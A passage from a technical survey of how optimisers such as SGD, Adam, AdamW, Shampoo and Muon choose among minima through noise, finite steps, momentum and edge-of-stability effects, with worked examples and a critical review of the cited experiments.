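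Li and colleagues replace SGD's gradient-flow projection with Φ_S(θ), the point that the preconditioned flow dθ/dt = −S∇L(θ) would reach with S held fixed. This point depends on S. From (4, ½), gradient flow ends at about (3.98, 0.25), while the flow with the preconditioner from the RMSprop example ends at (3.63, 0.28).

If Σ is the noise covariance of a whole batch and one step corresponds to a time of η², the position ζ on the manifold and the average v follow the coupled equations

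dζ = ∂Φ_S S Σ^½ dW + ½ ∂²Φ_S[SΣS] dt

dv = c(V(Σ(ζ)) − v) dt

where c = (1 − β₂)/η². ∂Φ_S is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ_S at ζ, and ∂²Φ_S[SΣS] sums its second derivatives, weighted by the entries of SΣS. The first term of dζ is random motion along the manifold, and the second is the drift from biased returns. The second equation moves v towards the noise variance at the current point, because the average gradient is zero there. The position therefore determines the noise, the noise gradually changes the preconditioner, and the preconditioner changes the drift.

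The proof reuses the results for SGD by changing coordinates. With S fixed, an adaptive method without momentum is ordinary SGD in the coordinates θ′ = S^(−½)θ, where the Hessian is S^½HS^½ and the noise covariance is S^½ΣS^½. As with SGD, the slow SDE does not depend on momentum, so it is the same for Adam and RMSprop.

The theorem assumes a smooth, bounded manifold, bounded gradients, β₁ no larger than a constant such as 0.9, and a fixed value of c. If the method starts close enough to the manifold, it takes on the order of (1/η)ln(1/η) steps to bring the loss within order η of its minimum, up to logarithmic factors. Over the next T/η² steps, the expected value of any smooth function of the projected position and v differs from the slow SDE's prediction by at most order η^0.25, again up to logarithmic factors.

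This exponent comes from dividing the run into blocks of about η^(−1.25) steps, or 5,600 steps at η = 0.001. About η^(−0.75) blocks cover the whole period, and each contributes an error of order η, so the total error is of order η^0.25. Longer blocks would each be less accurate, while shorter ones would add more errors where blocks meet.

### Label noise gives Adam a different measure of sharpness

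With fresh label noise, Σ = αH on the manifold, where α is the variance of the label errors divided by the batch size. The same relation holds in the coordinates θ′, so the method descends on the trace of S^½HS^½, with S treated as fixed at each moment. In the original coordinates, the random term disappears and the drift is

dζ = −(α/4) ∂Φ_S S ∇³L(ζ)[S] dt

Li and colleagues print α/2 instead of α/4 and put an extra factor of S in front. With S = I, their version gives −(α/2)∇_Γ tr H, which is twice the known drift for SGD. Their main equation omits the division by sums of Hessian eigenvalues that appears in SGD's slow SDE. Their appendix includes this division, and restoring it gives α/4, which also matches the rate found above for xy = 1. The extra S would generally push ζ off the manifold. Neither discrepancy changes where the drift is zero.

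Once v has caught up, vⱼ = αHⱼⱼ for Adam. With ε = 0, the entries of S are 1/√(αHⱼⱼ), so

∇³L[S] = Σⱼ ∇Hⱼⱼ/√(αHⱼⱼ) = (2/√α) ∇ Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

The last sum is tr(Diag(H)^½), where Diag(H) keeps only the diagonal entries of H. SGD reduces tr(H), the sum of the same entries without the square roots. The square roots make Adam favour curvature concentrated in a few parameters. Four parameters with Hⱼⱼ = 1 add 4 to both sums, while one parameter with Hⱼⱼ = 4 adds 4 to the trace but only 2 to Adam's sum.

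This result describes the effect of noise over a long period. Li and colleagues contrast it with an earlier analysis of full-batch Adam, which found a tendency towards higher sharpness over a shorter period when β₁ < β₂.

### The unit circle

The difference is clearest for the loss

L(u₁, u₂) = ½(u₁² + u₂² − 1)²

whose minimisers form the unit circle. It describes a model with output u₁²z₁ + u₂²z₂ and target 1, trained on a single example in which the features z₁ and z₂ both equal 1. On the circle, the diagonal entries of H are 4u₁² and 4u₂², so tr(H) is 4 everywhere and SGD has no preference. SGD cannot even move along the circle, because the gradient always points along the line through the origin and each step only rescales (u₁, u₂).

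Adam's measure is 2(|u₁| + |u₂|), which falls from 2.83 at (0.71, 0.71) to 2 at (1, 0). When u₁ > u₂ > 0, the slow equation with ε = 0 and v fully settled gives

d(u₁ − u₂)/dt = (u₁ − u₂)/(2u₁u₂)

so the larger parameter grows at the expense of the smaller one. From (0.8, 0.6), Adam comes close to (1, 0) after about 11,000 steps at η = 0.01. On a new input with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, the model's output rises from 0.64 to 1 as Adam drifts. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), Adam would instead end near (0, 1), and the output would fall to 0. The noise makes the model rely on one feature, but the starting point determines which one.

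Li and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a tilted ellipse, which generalizes this circle. SGD moves to the flattest points of the ellipse, and Adam stops closer to an axis, where one parameter is nearly zero.

They prove only that the gradient of tr(Diag(H)^½) along the manifold is zero wherever the drift stops, which is weaker than proving that Adam minimises this measure. On the circle with ε = 0, the gradient is zero only at the four diagonal points, such as (0.71, 0.71), where the measure is highest. At the axes the measure has a kink, so its gradient is undefined. The drift equation shows that Adam leaves the diagonal points. A positive ε smooths the kinks, so the gradient is zero at the axes too.

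A second difficulty arises as Adam nears an axis, because one entry of v approaches zero. The theorem requires S(v) to be smooth down to v = 0, but 1/(√v + ε) has an infinite slope there. Putting ε inside the square root would remove this problem.

### Between SGD and Adam

With a positive ε, each term √Hⱼⱼ in Adam's measure becomes

√Hⱼⱼ − (ε/√α) ln(1 + √(αHⱼⱼ)/ε)

Here √(αHⱼⱼ) is the standard deviation of the gradient noise in parameter j. If it is far above ε, the logarithmic term is negligible and Adam's measure is unchanged. If it is far below ε, the expression is approximately √α·Hⱼⱼ/(2ε), which is proportional to SGD's measure. The default ε of 10⁻⁸ therefore matters only for parameters with extremely small gradients. Li and colleagues note that an earlier result, that Adam has the same implicit bias as SGD, required gradient entries no larger than ε.

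They also introduce AdamE, a version of Adam that divides by v^q + ε instead of √v + ε, with q between 0 and 1. Under label noise with ε = 0, it reduces tr(Diag(H)^(1−q)). Larger values of q bias AdamE more strongly toward the axes of the unit circle.

| q | Measure | At (1, 0) | At (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SGD with momentum) | tr(H) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | tr(Diag(H)^0.75) | 2.83 | 3.36 |
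| 0.5 (Adam) | tr(Diag(H)^0.5) | 2 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | tr(Diag(H)^0.25) | 1.41 | 2.38 |

Adam-mini and Adalayer save memory by sharing one entry of v across a block or layer of parameters. A block of n parameters then contributes √(n·tr H_b) to the measure, where H_b is the part of the Hessian for that block. Within a block, the measure depends only on the trace, as for SGD. Because of the square root, the measure is still smaller when curvature is concentrated in a few blocks. If u₁ and u₂ shared a block, the measure would be √8 everywhere on the circle and the preference for the axes would disappear.

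### Sparse regression

In a diagonal linear network with features of ±1, SGD's measure, the trace of H, has a minimum of 4Σ|wⱼ| for given weights wⱼ. Adam's measure sums the square roots of the diagonal entries of H, so its minimum is 2Σ√|wⱼ|, which favours sparse weights more strongly. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) both fit the data perfectly, but SGD's measure is 1.5 times as large for the second as for the first, and Adam's is 2.37 times as large.

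Li and colleagues tested this on a target with 50 non-zero weights out of 10,000. They trained with label noise until the training and test losses converged, and counted a test loss below 1 as recovery. Adam's test loss dropped sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as the number of examples increased. Both reached a low test loss with fewer than 1,000 examples.

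They also ran AdamE with q from 0.01 to 0.9 and report the same sudden recovery even for small positive q. They attribute the difference from SGD to preconditioning, but the theory predicts a gradual change as q increases. At q = 0.01, AdamE's measure is tr(Diag(H)^0.99), nearly the same as SGD's. Some of the gap may therefore come from how quickly or completely each method finishes its drift.

They do not prove a recovery guarantee for Adam like the one for label-noise SGD. Such a proof would be harder because Σ√|wⱼ| can have many local minima among the perfect fits, just as it has a minimum at each point where the unit circle crosses an axis. Sparsity may also have sources other than noise. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) models optimisers as continuous flows and finds that greater depth helps diagonal networks recover sparse targets.

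### Matrix factorisation

Adam did worse than SGD in the second experiment, which used linear networks with two and five layers. The product of the layers' weight matrices had to match a low-rank target matrix, which has only a few independent directions. The training data were linear measurements of the target, with fresh Gaussian noise added at each step.

At both depths, Adam reduced tr(Diag(H)^½) sharply, while tr(H) stayed high and did not fall steadily. Adam ended with a lower tr(Diag(H)^½) than SGD but a higher tr(H) and a higher test error, although the training errors were similar. Earlier theoretical work had shown that reducing tr(H) in this problem is roughly equivalent to reducing the sum of the product matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam's test error was higher because reducing tr(Diag(H)^½) does not favour low rank.

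That explanation is doubtful for two layers. If the measurements weight all directions equally, the diagonal Hessian entry of a first-layer weight is proportional to the squared length of its hidden unit's outgoing weight vector, and the entry of a second-layer weight is proportional to the squared length of its hidden unit's incoming weight vector. Adam's measure therefore sums the lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors, which favours few hidden units and therefore low rank. For a given product matrix, the lowest value of this measure is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the singular values, which favours low rank even more strongly than SGD's measure does.

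Adam may instead have stopped at a local minimum of its measure. It can also lower the measure without lowering the rank, because rotating the hidden units changes tr(Diag(H)^½) but not the product matrix or tr(H). The experiment shows that Adam and SGD reach different solutions under label noise, as predicted, but it does not explain why Adam's solution has the higher test error.

### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

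Rotating the parameter space generally changes the diagonal entries of H but not the trace. In the unit circle example, the loss has the same formula in the new parameters (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so Adam moves towards the new axes, which are the diagonals it moved away from before the rotation. Adam's bias towards sparse solutions therefore helps only if the target is sparse in the parameters that the network uses.

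Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained transformers worse after random rotations of their parameter space. They note that SGD's path rotates with the coordinates, so its performance would not change. The experiment shows that the coordinates also matter for Adam in practical networks, though it measured how well Adam trains, not which minimum it selects.

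Whether the selected solution looks flat or sharp may also depend on the measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compared SGD and Adam on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It measured sharpness in two ways, one using ordinary distances between parameters and the other using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to each parameter.

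| After 25 epochs | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharpness | 760 | 1,078 |
| Fisher-based sharpness | 358,998 | 237,012 |
| Test accuracy | 79.6% | 77.8% |

Adam's solution was sharper than SGD's by the ordinary measure but flatter by the Fisher-based one. The paper proposes that every preconditioned optimiser favours minima that are flat in its own geometry, and this proposal is consistent with the descent on the trace of S^½HS^½. The evidence is limited because the table comes from one random seed and the comparison changes the optimiser without isolating the noise. SGD's ordinary sharpness also rose from 680 to 822 between epochs 5 and 30, so these runs do not show a slow drift towards flatter solutions.

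### How fast v must change

The theorem keeps c = (1 − β₂)/η² fixed as η shrinks, so halving η requires dividing 1 − β₂ by four, for example from 0.001 to 0.00025. Li and colleagues explain that a v that changes much faster is hard to analyse, while one that changes much more slowly would hardly adapt. They leave other scalings, such as 1 − β₂ proportional to η^1.5, for future work.

Adam's default values of η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999 give c = 1,000, so v adjusts long before the position has moved far along the manifold. The theory also requires v to change slowly compared with individual excursions. Near (4, ¼) on xy = 1, an excursion lasts about 120 steps at η = 0.001 with label errors of ±½. The default β₂ meets this requirement because v averages over a much longer period. If β₂ is 0.95, v averages over only about 20 steps and largely follows each excursion, so the drift should be weaker,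 as in the extreme case of SignSGD.

### Weight decay can reverse the preference

Li and colleagues also leave weight decay, including AdamW's decoupled form, to future work. This omission matters because decay of strength w moves the parameters by an amount of order ηw per step, while the noise drift is of order η². With η = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the decay is about 100 times stronger.

On the unit circle it also acts in the opposite direction. Each step of decay shrinks u₁ − u₂ by a factor of 1 − ηw and pulls the parameters inside the circle. Once v has settled, Adam's return to the circle moves u₁ and u₂ by nearly equal amounts, so it does not restore the difference. Combining the two effects gives an average change per step of

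η(η/(2u₁u₂) − w)(u₁ − u₂)

At (0.8, 0.6), the bracket is about 0.001 − 0.1, so AdamW moves towards (0.71, 0.71), where it uses both features equally. The noise drift is the larger term only very close to an axis, where the smaller parameter is below about 0.005. This agrees with separate work by Xie and Li, cited by Li and colleagues, which relates AdamW to optimisation with a limit on the largest parameter. On the circle, the larger of the two parameters is smallest at the diagonal points.

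If the penalty ½w(u₁² + u₂²) is part of the loss instead, it has the same value everywhere on the circle, so it creates no preference among its points. The prediction for Adam therefore does not apply to AdamW, even in the two-parameter case.

### Shampoo and Muon

Shampoo preconditions a whole weight matrix, using one average for its rows and another for its columns. It fits the general class, but Li and colleagues find no explicit measure that it reduces under label noise. They show that, even when H is diagonal, the vector field that would have to be such a measure's gradient is not the gradient of any function. Shampoo still has a slow SDE, but its drift may not be descent on a single measure of sharpness.

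Muon replaces every non-zero singular value of a weight matrix's gradient with 1, so strong and weak directions receive steps of equal size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, study how gradient noise changes this. In a two-layer linear network, let a be the learned strength of one direction and a* its target strength. With suitable units of time in each case, they derive

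full batch: da/dt = √a until a reaches a*

strong noise: da/dt = √a (a* − a)

Noise often reverses the sign of a weak gradient, so on average Muon makes less progress in weak directions. SignSGD behaves similarly when noise dominates. Starting near zero, full-batch Muon initially learns directions with a* = 4 and a* = 1 at the same speed. With strong noise, the a* = 4 direction soon becomes about 16 times as large as the a* = 1 direction. Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models.

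This effect occurs while the loss is still falling, before any drift along a manifold, and may favour different solutions from that drift. In the diagonal version of their model with very small initial parameters, the noisy flow at depth 2 has a bias related to Σ|wⱼ|^1.5, compared with Σ|wⱼ| for gradient flow. The noisy flow therefore favours sparsity less than gradient flow does, while Adam's slow drift under label noise, with its measure Σ√|wⱼ|, favours it more.

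## Finite steps and momentum: selection with and without noise

An optimiser's path differs from gradient flow because gradients are noisy, steps have finite length, and momentum keeps old gradients in the update. The last two effects also occur in full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, and there they can lead to a flatter or a sharper minimum. With small batches they combine with the noise, which can reverse which of the two they favour.

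### The first correction for finite steps

Over a time η, the changing slope shifts gradient flow by about ½η²H∇L relative to one step of gradient descent, as it does in the conventional SDE. Subtracting ½ηH∇L from the drift of the flow removes the difference. Since H∇L = ½∇‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is gradient flow on a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) proved in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that one step of gradient descent with step size η differs from ordinary gradient flow by order η², but from a corrected flow by only order η³. The extra term in the corrected flow penalises steep slopes, so they predicted that larger steps would lead to flatter minima.

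The gradient is zero at every minimum, so the extra term vanishes there and can only change the path gradient descent takes to it. On the loss ½(xy − 1)², the modified loss is L·(1 + ½η(x² + y²)), which favours the flatter part of the curve of minima, xy = 1. Each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)², which makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Starting from (4, ½), gradient flow ends where the trace of H is 15.88, and gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends where it is 15.64. Gradient descent stops once xy = 1, whereas fresh label noise would keep SGD moving towards (1, 1).

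Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Larger learning rates raised the peak test accuracy, and at that peak the gradients were smaller and the loss surface flatter. Changing the learning rate has other effects too, so they also added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%, which is more direct evidence that the penalty can help. Their claim that larger networks are regularised more strongly is less well supported. They average the squared gradient over the parameters and include the number of parameters in the coefficient, but that number cancels in the product, (η/4)‖∇L‖², which depends on network size only through the gradient.

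### What sampling adds

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to batches. They assume that training uses every example exactly once per epoch, in m batches. To first order in η, the order of the batches makes no difference and the epoch moves the parameters by −mη∇L, without any noise. At second order, each batch's gradient depends on the steps that came before it. Averaged over all orders, every pair of different batches contributes equally, but no batch contributes a term with itself. Because of these missing terms, the average path follows gradient flow on

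L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/(4B)) · ((N − B)/(N − 1)) · tr Σ

where N is the number of training examples. The last term penalises the variance of the gradients between examples, and it disappears in full-batch training.

The batch term can remain positive at a minimum of L. For example, the training set for the model xy might contain the same input twice, with fixed targets of 1.5 and 0.5. The training loss is then lowest on the curve xy = 1, where tr Σ is ¼(x² + y²). With one example per batch, the batch term is η(x² + y²)/16, and descent on it multiplies x² − y² by exp(−η²k/4) over k steps. The slow SDE gives the same rate for fresh label errors of ±½.

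More generally, Σ = σ²H under label noise, so the batch term is proportional to tr H and produces the slow SDE's drift. The two theories can disagree for other kinds of noise. For example, if Σ is the same everywhere, the batch term has no effect, but the slow SDE still moves SGD towards lower curvature. Smith and colleagues consider a short epoch in which the noise of different batches cancels before large fluctuations build up, while the slow SDE assumes the fluctuations have reached their full size.

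Smith and colleagues also tested whether the conventional SDE explains the benefit of SGD. They took n successive steps on the same batch, each with learning rate η/n, before drawing the next batch. This procedure has the same conventional SDE as ordinary SGD, but its batch term is n times smaller. After 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy of a Wide-ResNet fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16, even though training with n = 16 took 16 times as many steps.

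The result is strong evidence against explanations that depend only on the conventional SDE's noise level, η/B. It does not show that noise is irrelevant, because the batch term depends on Σ. It also does not rule out the slow drift, because on xy = 1 with label noise, taking n smaller steps on each target also makes the drift n times weaker.

In a second experiment, they added the regulariser to the loss and trained with a small learning rate of 2⁻⁹. The best regulariser strength was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate without the regulariser. The benefit of a large learning rate also shrank. Without the regulariser, the learning rate with the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one with the highest training accuracy, but with it the two were equal.

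These matches are better than the derivation gives reason to expect. The theory requires mη to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 32 give about 1,560 steps per epoch, and mη is about 24 at η = 2⁻⁶.

### Momentum and old gradients

With momentum, the update is a sum of past gradients in which the gradient from j steps ago has weight βʲ. That gradient belongs to an earlier point. If the gradient changes slowly, the parameters j steps ago were near θ + jη∇L/(1 − β), where the gradient was about ∇L + jηH∇L/(1 − β). The old gradients therefore add a further multiple of H∇L to the update, which again acts as a penalty on ‖∇L‖². Together with the finite-step correction, full-batch gradient descent with momentum follows gradient flow on

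L + (η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²)) ‖∇L‖²

apart from a constant change of speed. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, give this result as the starting point for their analysis of Adam. At β = 0.9, the coefficient is 190 times as large as without momentum. Most of the increase remains after allowing for the longer steps. If plain gradient descent uses the matching learning rate η/(1 − β), the coefficient with momentum is still 19 times larger.

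The effect on the batch term is different. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate that old gradients contribute

(ηβ/(2(1 − β)(1 + β))) · tr Σ/B

to the modified loss. The finite length of the steps adds η/(4(1 + β)) · tr Σ/B, and the sum is η/(4(1 − β)) · tr Σ/B. Plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β) has the same term. Momentum therefore strengthens the penalty on the full-batch gradient but leaves the noise penalty unchanged, in agreement with the theorem that it does not alter the slow SDE.

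### Two memories in full-batch Adam

Adam's two running averages, m and v, have opposite effects. Without noise and with negligible ε, each parameter moves by about η per step against the sign of its gradient. The parameters j steps ago were therefore near θ + jη·sign(∇L), where the gradient was about

∇L + jη∇‖∇L‖₁

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradients in m are on average β₁/(1 − β₁) steps old, and those in v are β₂/(1 − β₂) steps old. Dividing m by √v subtracts one age from the other, so Adam behaves as if the loss were

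L + ηc‖∇L‖₁, with c = β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

With the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, a common choice for language models, makes it −10, and it is 0 when β₁ and β₂ are equal. A negative coefficient pushes training towards larger gradient norms. Since r‖∇L‖₁ is approximately the most the loss can rise when each parameter moves by at most r, Cattaneo and colleagues conclude that full-batch Adam usually moves towards sharper regions.

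When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for thousands of epochs, raising β₂ at β₁ = 0.99 increased the gradient norm and lowered test accuracy. Raising β₁ at β₂ = 0.999 reduced the gradient norm and improved test accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results. No run had sampling noise, so the differences came from Adam's moving averages. The experiments do not establish that sharpness caused the lower accuracy, because the change in settings could have lowered it in another way.

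The formula also has a limited range. If √ε is much larger than the gradient entries, as may happen late in training, dividing by √v no longer matters and Adam penalises ‖∇L‖², as gradient descent with momentum does. A large β₂ causes a different problem. With β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, a parameter can have moved by about 1, on average, since the gradients in v were computed. The gradient of a typical network is unlikely to change linearly over that distance, so the value −990 indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. At β₂ = 0.95 the distance is only 0.019. Cattaneo and colleagues avoided settings with β₁ and β₂ very far apart in their experiments, because these can cause large spikes in the loss that a smooth flow cannot reproduce.

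### How batch noise reverses the effect of β₂

Noise changes the comparison between m and v because it raises the squared gradients in v even when the average gradient is small. The strength of this effect depends on the simple noise scale,

tr Σ / ‖∇L‖²

which is approximately the batch size at which the noise in the batch gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Cattaneo and Shigida expand Adam's update to second order in the noise and find that the coefficient c gains a positive term proportional to the noise scale divided by the batch size. Their formula gives the following totals at β₁ = 0.9.

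| Batch size | β₂ = 0.9 | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch (no noise) | 0 | −10 | −990 |
| 10 × the noise scale | 0.8 | −7.2 | −791 |
| 2 × the noise scale | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 8.0 | 18 | 999 |

When the batch size is above about twice the noise scale, raising β₂ makes the coefficient more negative and pushes Adam towards sharper regions. At smaller batch sizes, raising β₂ strengthens the push towards flatter regions. With β₂ held at 0.999, the effect of β₁ reverses at about the noise scale. A larger β₁ favours flatter regions for batches above that size and sharper regions for batches below it. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the default β₁ and β₂ for small batches and setting β₁ equal to β₂ for large ones.

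The table depends on several simplifications. The formula replaces each parameter's noise-to-gradient ratio with one average. It also drops three terms, two because their coefficients are small and one because of a heuristic argument. The expansion may be inaccurate for very small batches, where the noise is strongest. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore claim to predict the direction of the effect and the approximate batch size at which it reverses, but not the best setting. They expect the reversal to be more gradual in practice than in the formula.

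### Tests on language models

In their first experiment, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a transformer of about 55 million parameters on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept β₁ at 0.9, varied β₂, and used batch sizes from 32 to 16,384. They trained each model until it overfitted and recorded its lowest validation perplexity. A larger β₂ mostly helped with small batches and hurt with large ones, and the change was gradual.

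Sharpness measurements only partly support the mechanism. With batches of 64, the worst-case rise in loss followed β₂ closely, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.98. With batches of 4,096, that correlation was only 0.19, although the gradient's 1-norm still followed β₂ at 0.91. The theory predicts how the 1-norm behaves, so the mismatch at large batches arises because this norm approximates sharpness poorly there.

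The second experiment trained a Llama-style language model with 280 million parameters on 25 billion tokens of text, about 90 per parameter. Training passed over the data once, with batches of either 64 or 1,024 sequences. The preferred direction for β₂ again reversed between the two batch sizes, although validation loss varied by only about 0.05 within each sweep.

This run is weaker evidence for a preference between minima. In a single pass there is no overfitting to prevent, as Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge, so a lower validation loss may simply mean that training progressed faster. They suggest that sharpness could still matter when the model is later fine-tuned or its numerical precision is reduced. The run also used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, which the theory leaves out, and only one peak learning rate. They measured sharpness on 1,024 validation sequences because using the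 whole training set would have taken too much computation.

### Why noisy Adam can also reduce sharpness

The result for full-batch Adam and the slow SDE describe different parts of training, although they appear to contradict each other. In the slow SDE, label noise makes Adam reduce tr(Diag(H)^½).

| | Correction from old gradients | Slow SDE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | about 1/η | about 1/η² |
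| Position | on the way down, where the gradient is not zero | close to the minimiser manifold |
| Noise | absent, or a correction to the gradient | larger than the gradient |
| β₂ as η shrinks | fixed | approaches 1, with 1 − β₂ proportional to η² |
| Measure of sharpness | 1-norm of the gradient | tr(Diag(H)^½), for label noise |

At η = 0.001, the first analysis covers about 1,000 steps, too few for noise to move Adam far along the manifold. The second covers about 1,000,000 steps, during which Adam stays near points where the full-batch gradient is zero. The gradient's 1-norm is zero all along the manifold, so it cannot favour one minimum over another, but the diagonal of H still differs between minima.

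How an analysis treats β₂ determines what v contains. With β₂ fixed, v stays close to the current squared gradient as η shrinks, and the first analysis treats the lag in v as a small correction. In the slow SDE, v is mainly the noise variance.

A single run of large-batch Adam with β₂ above β₁ may therefore approach the manifold at a relatively sharp point and then drift slowly towards lower tr(Diag(H)^½), provided that training continues long enough and some noise remains. Weight decay could cancel this drift, as it does on the unit circle. The two analyses conflict less for small batches, because the noise makes the coefficient in the first analysis positive as well. Neither result implies that Adam's minimum is flatter or sharper than SGD's in general, since that depends on the measure of sharpness and on how long training lasts.

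### The edge of stability

The corrections above assume small steps, and they fail once gradient descent jumps across a minimum. On the loss ½λθ², one step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, while the corrected flow multiplies it by exp(−ηλ − ½η²λ²). At ηλ = 0.1 both factors are about 0.900. At ηλ = 1.5 the factor is −0.5 for gradient descent and +0.07 for the flow, because a smooth path cannot cross the minimum. When ηλ exceeds 2, each step of gradient descent lands farther from the minimum than the last.

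A neural network can cross this threshold during training because its curvature often rises as the loss falls, which is called progressive sharpening. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the largest eigenvalue of H rises to about 2/η in full-batch training and then stays near that value, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. The threshold is 200 at η = 0.01 and 100 at η = 0.02.

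The curvature stays near 2/η because of the same third-derivative term that produces the drift from noise. Once λ_max exceeds 2/η, the parameters jump from one side of a valley to the other, with displacements e and −e along the direction of highest curvature. On average, these displacements push the parameters towards lower curvature, as noise does, but they come from the instability rather than from sampling. When λ_max falls below 2/η, the jumps shrink and the curvature can rise again.

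The curve xy = 1 shows how much the threshold matters. Starting again at (4, ½), gradient descent with η = 0.13 cannot settle where gradient flow ends, because the trace there is 15.88, above 2/η ≈ 15.4. It jumps across the curve many times and settles where the trace is about 13.7. At η = 0.1, just below the threshold for this start, the trace was 15.64. Raising the learning rate by 30% therefore lowers the trace about nine times as far below its gradient flow value, without any noise. Gradient descent ends well below 2/η here because the curvature on this loss does not tend to rise again.

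*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes such motion by its average over time. For one unstable direction with curvature λ, the average path follows

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½s∇λ

where s is the average squared size of the jumps. If the first term alone would raise λ at a rate a, then λ stays at 2/η when s = 2a/‖∇λ‖². This determines s without following each jump. The paper reports that central flows predict the long-term paths of neural networks accurately, but it tests them only on small networks and datasets because they are expensive to compute. They become less accurate at large learning rates, work better for squared error than for cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), and may fail for networks with ReLU activations.

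Adam has a similar threshold, but it applies to the curvature after division by √v. With v held fixed and ε negligible, the oscillation grows when the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian exceeds

2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. The threshold is 19 times higher than for gradient descent because averaging cancels most of a gradient that changes sign at every step.

For example, if √v is 0.001 for every parameter and η is 0.001, the limit on the ordinary curvature is 38. If √v grows to 0.01, the limit rises to 380. Adam can therefore move into regions of higher curvature if its gradients also grow, whereas gradient descent at a fixed learning rate has a fixed limit. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues studied this regime in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), and *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) models it with an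 implementation based on the central-flows code.

Cattaneo and colleagues cite the evidence on the edge of stability as a limitation of their theory, because curvature near the threshold may be too high for their assumption that derivatives are bounded. Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations near instability explain part of the benefit of small-batch SGD.

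## When noise selects sharper or simpler solutions

On the minimiser manifold, SGD's modified loss differs between solutions only in the batch term, which is proportional to tr Σ. If SGD minimises the modified loss, it therefore moves towards the solution with the least gradient noise. In a model with one output and label noise of constant variance, that solution also has the smallest trace of the Hessian H. With several outputs, the solution with the least gradient noise can be far from the one with the smallest tr H, and noise can make SGD's solution sharper.

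### Gradient noise and curvature with several outputs

Suppose a model has outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, trained with squared error, and the label noise in output j is independent with variance sⱼ². The noise may be fresh at each step or consist of fixed errors that the model cannot fit. At a solution where it is the only remaining error,

tr H = average of |∇f₁|² + |∇f₂|² + …

tr Σ = average of s₁²|∇f₁|² + s₂²|∇f₂|² + …

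If all the variances are equal, tr Σ is a fixed multiple of tr H, so minimising one minimises the other. If they differ, a solution can have a low tr Σ but a large tr H when its noisy outputs respond weakly to the parameters and its less noisy outputs respond strongly.

In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) work this out exactly for a deep linear network, which has D layers, no activation functions and output W_D⋯W₁x. The targets are Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random label noise with covariance Σ_ε. At every minimum, the product of the weight matrices equals V. Replacing W₂ and W₁ with W₂A and A⁻¹W₁, for any invertible matrix A, leaves this product unchanged. This rescaling symmetry is the matrix version of moving along xy = 1.

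As on that curve, some minimisers are arbitrarily sharp. With two layers, two inputs with identity covariance, two outputs and V = I, the trace of H is 2(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The trace is 8 when both matrices are the identity. Multiplying W₂ by 10 and dividing W₁ by 10 raises the trace to about 400 without changing the output.

Xu and colleagues assume that SGD selects the minimiser with the smallest tr Σ, and prove that all such minimisers have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The selected sharpness is therefore independent of the starting point, and they split it into two parts:

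tr H = T_min + Δ

T_min is the lowest trace of any solution, which the task and architecture require. Δ is the amount that SGD adds.

### Two layers and two outputs

Apart from rotations of the hidden units, the selected solution in the two-output example has W₁ = diag(a₁, a₂) and W₂ = diag(1/a₁, 1/a₂). The two quantities are then

tr H = 2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

tr Σ = (s₁² + s₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(s₁²/a₁² + s₂²/a₂²)

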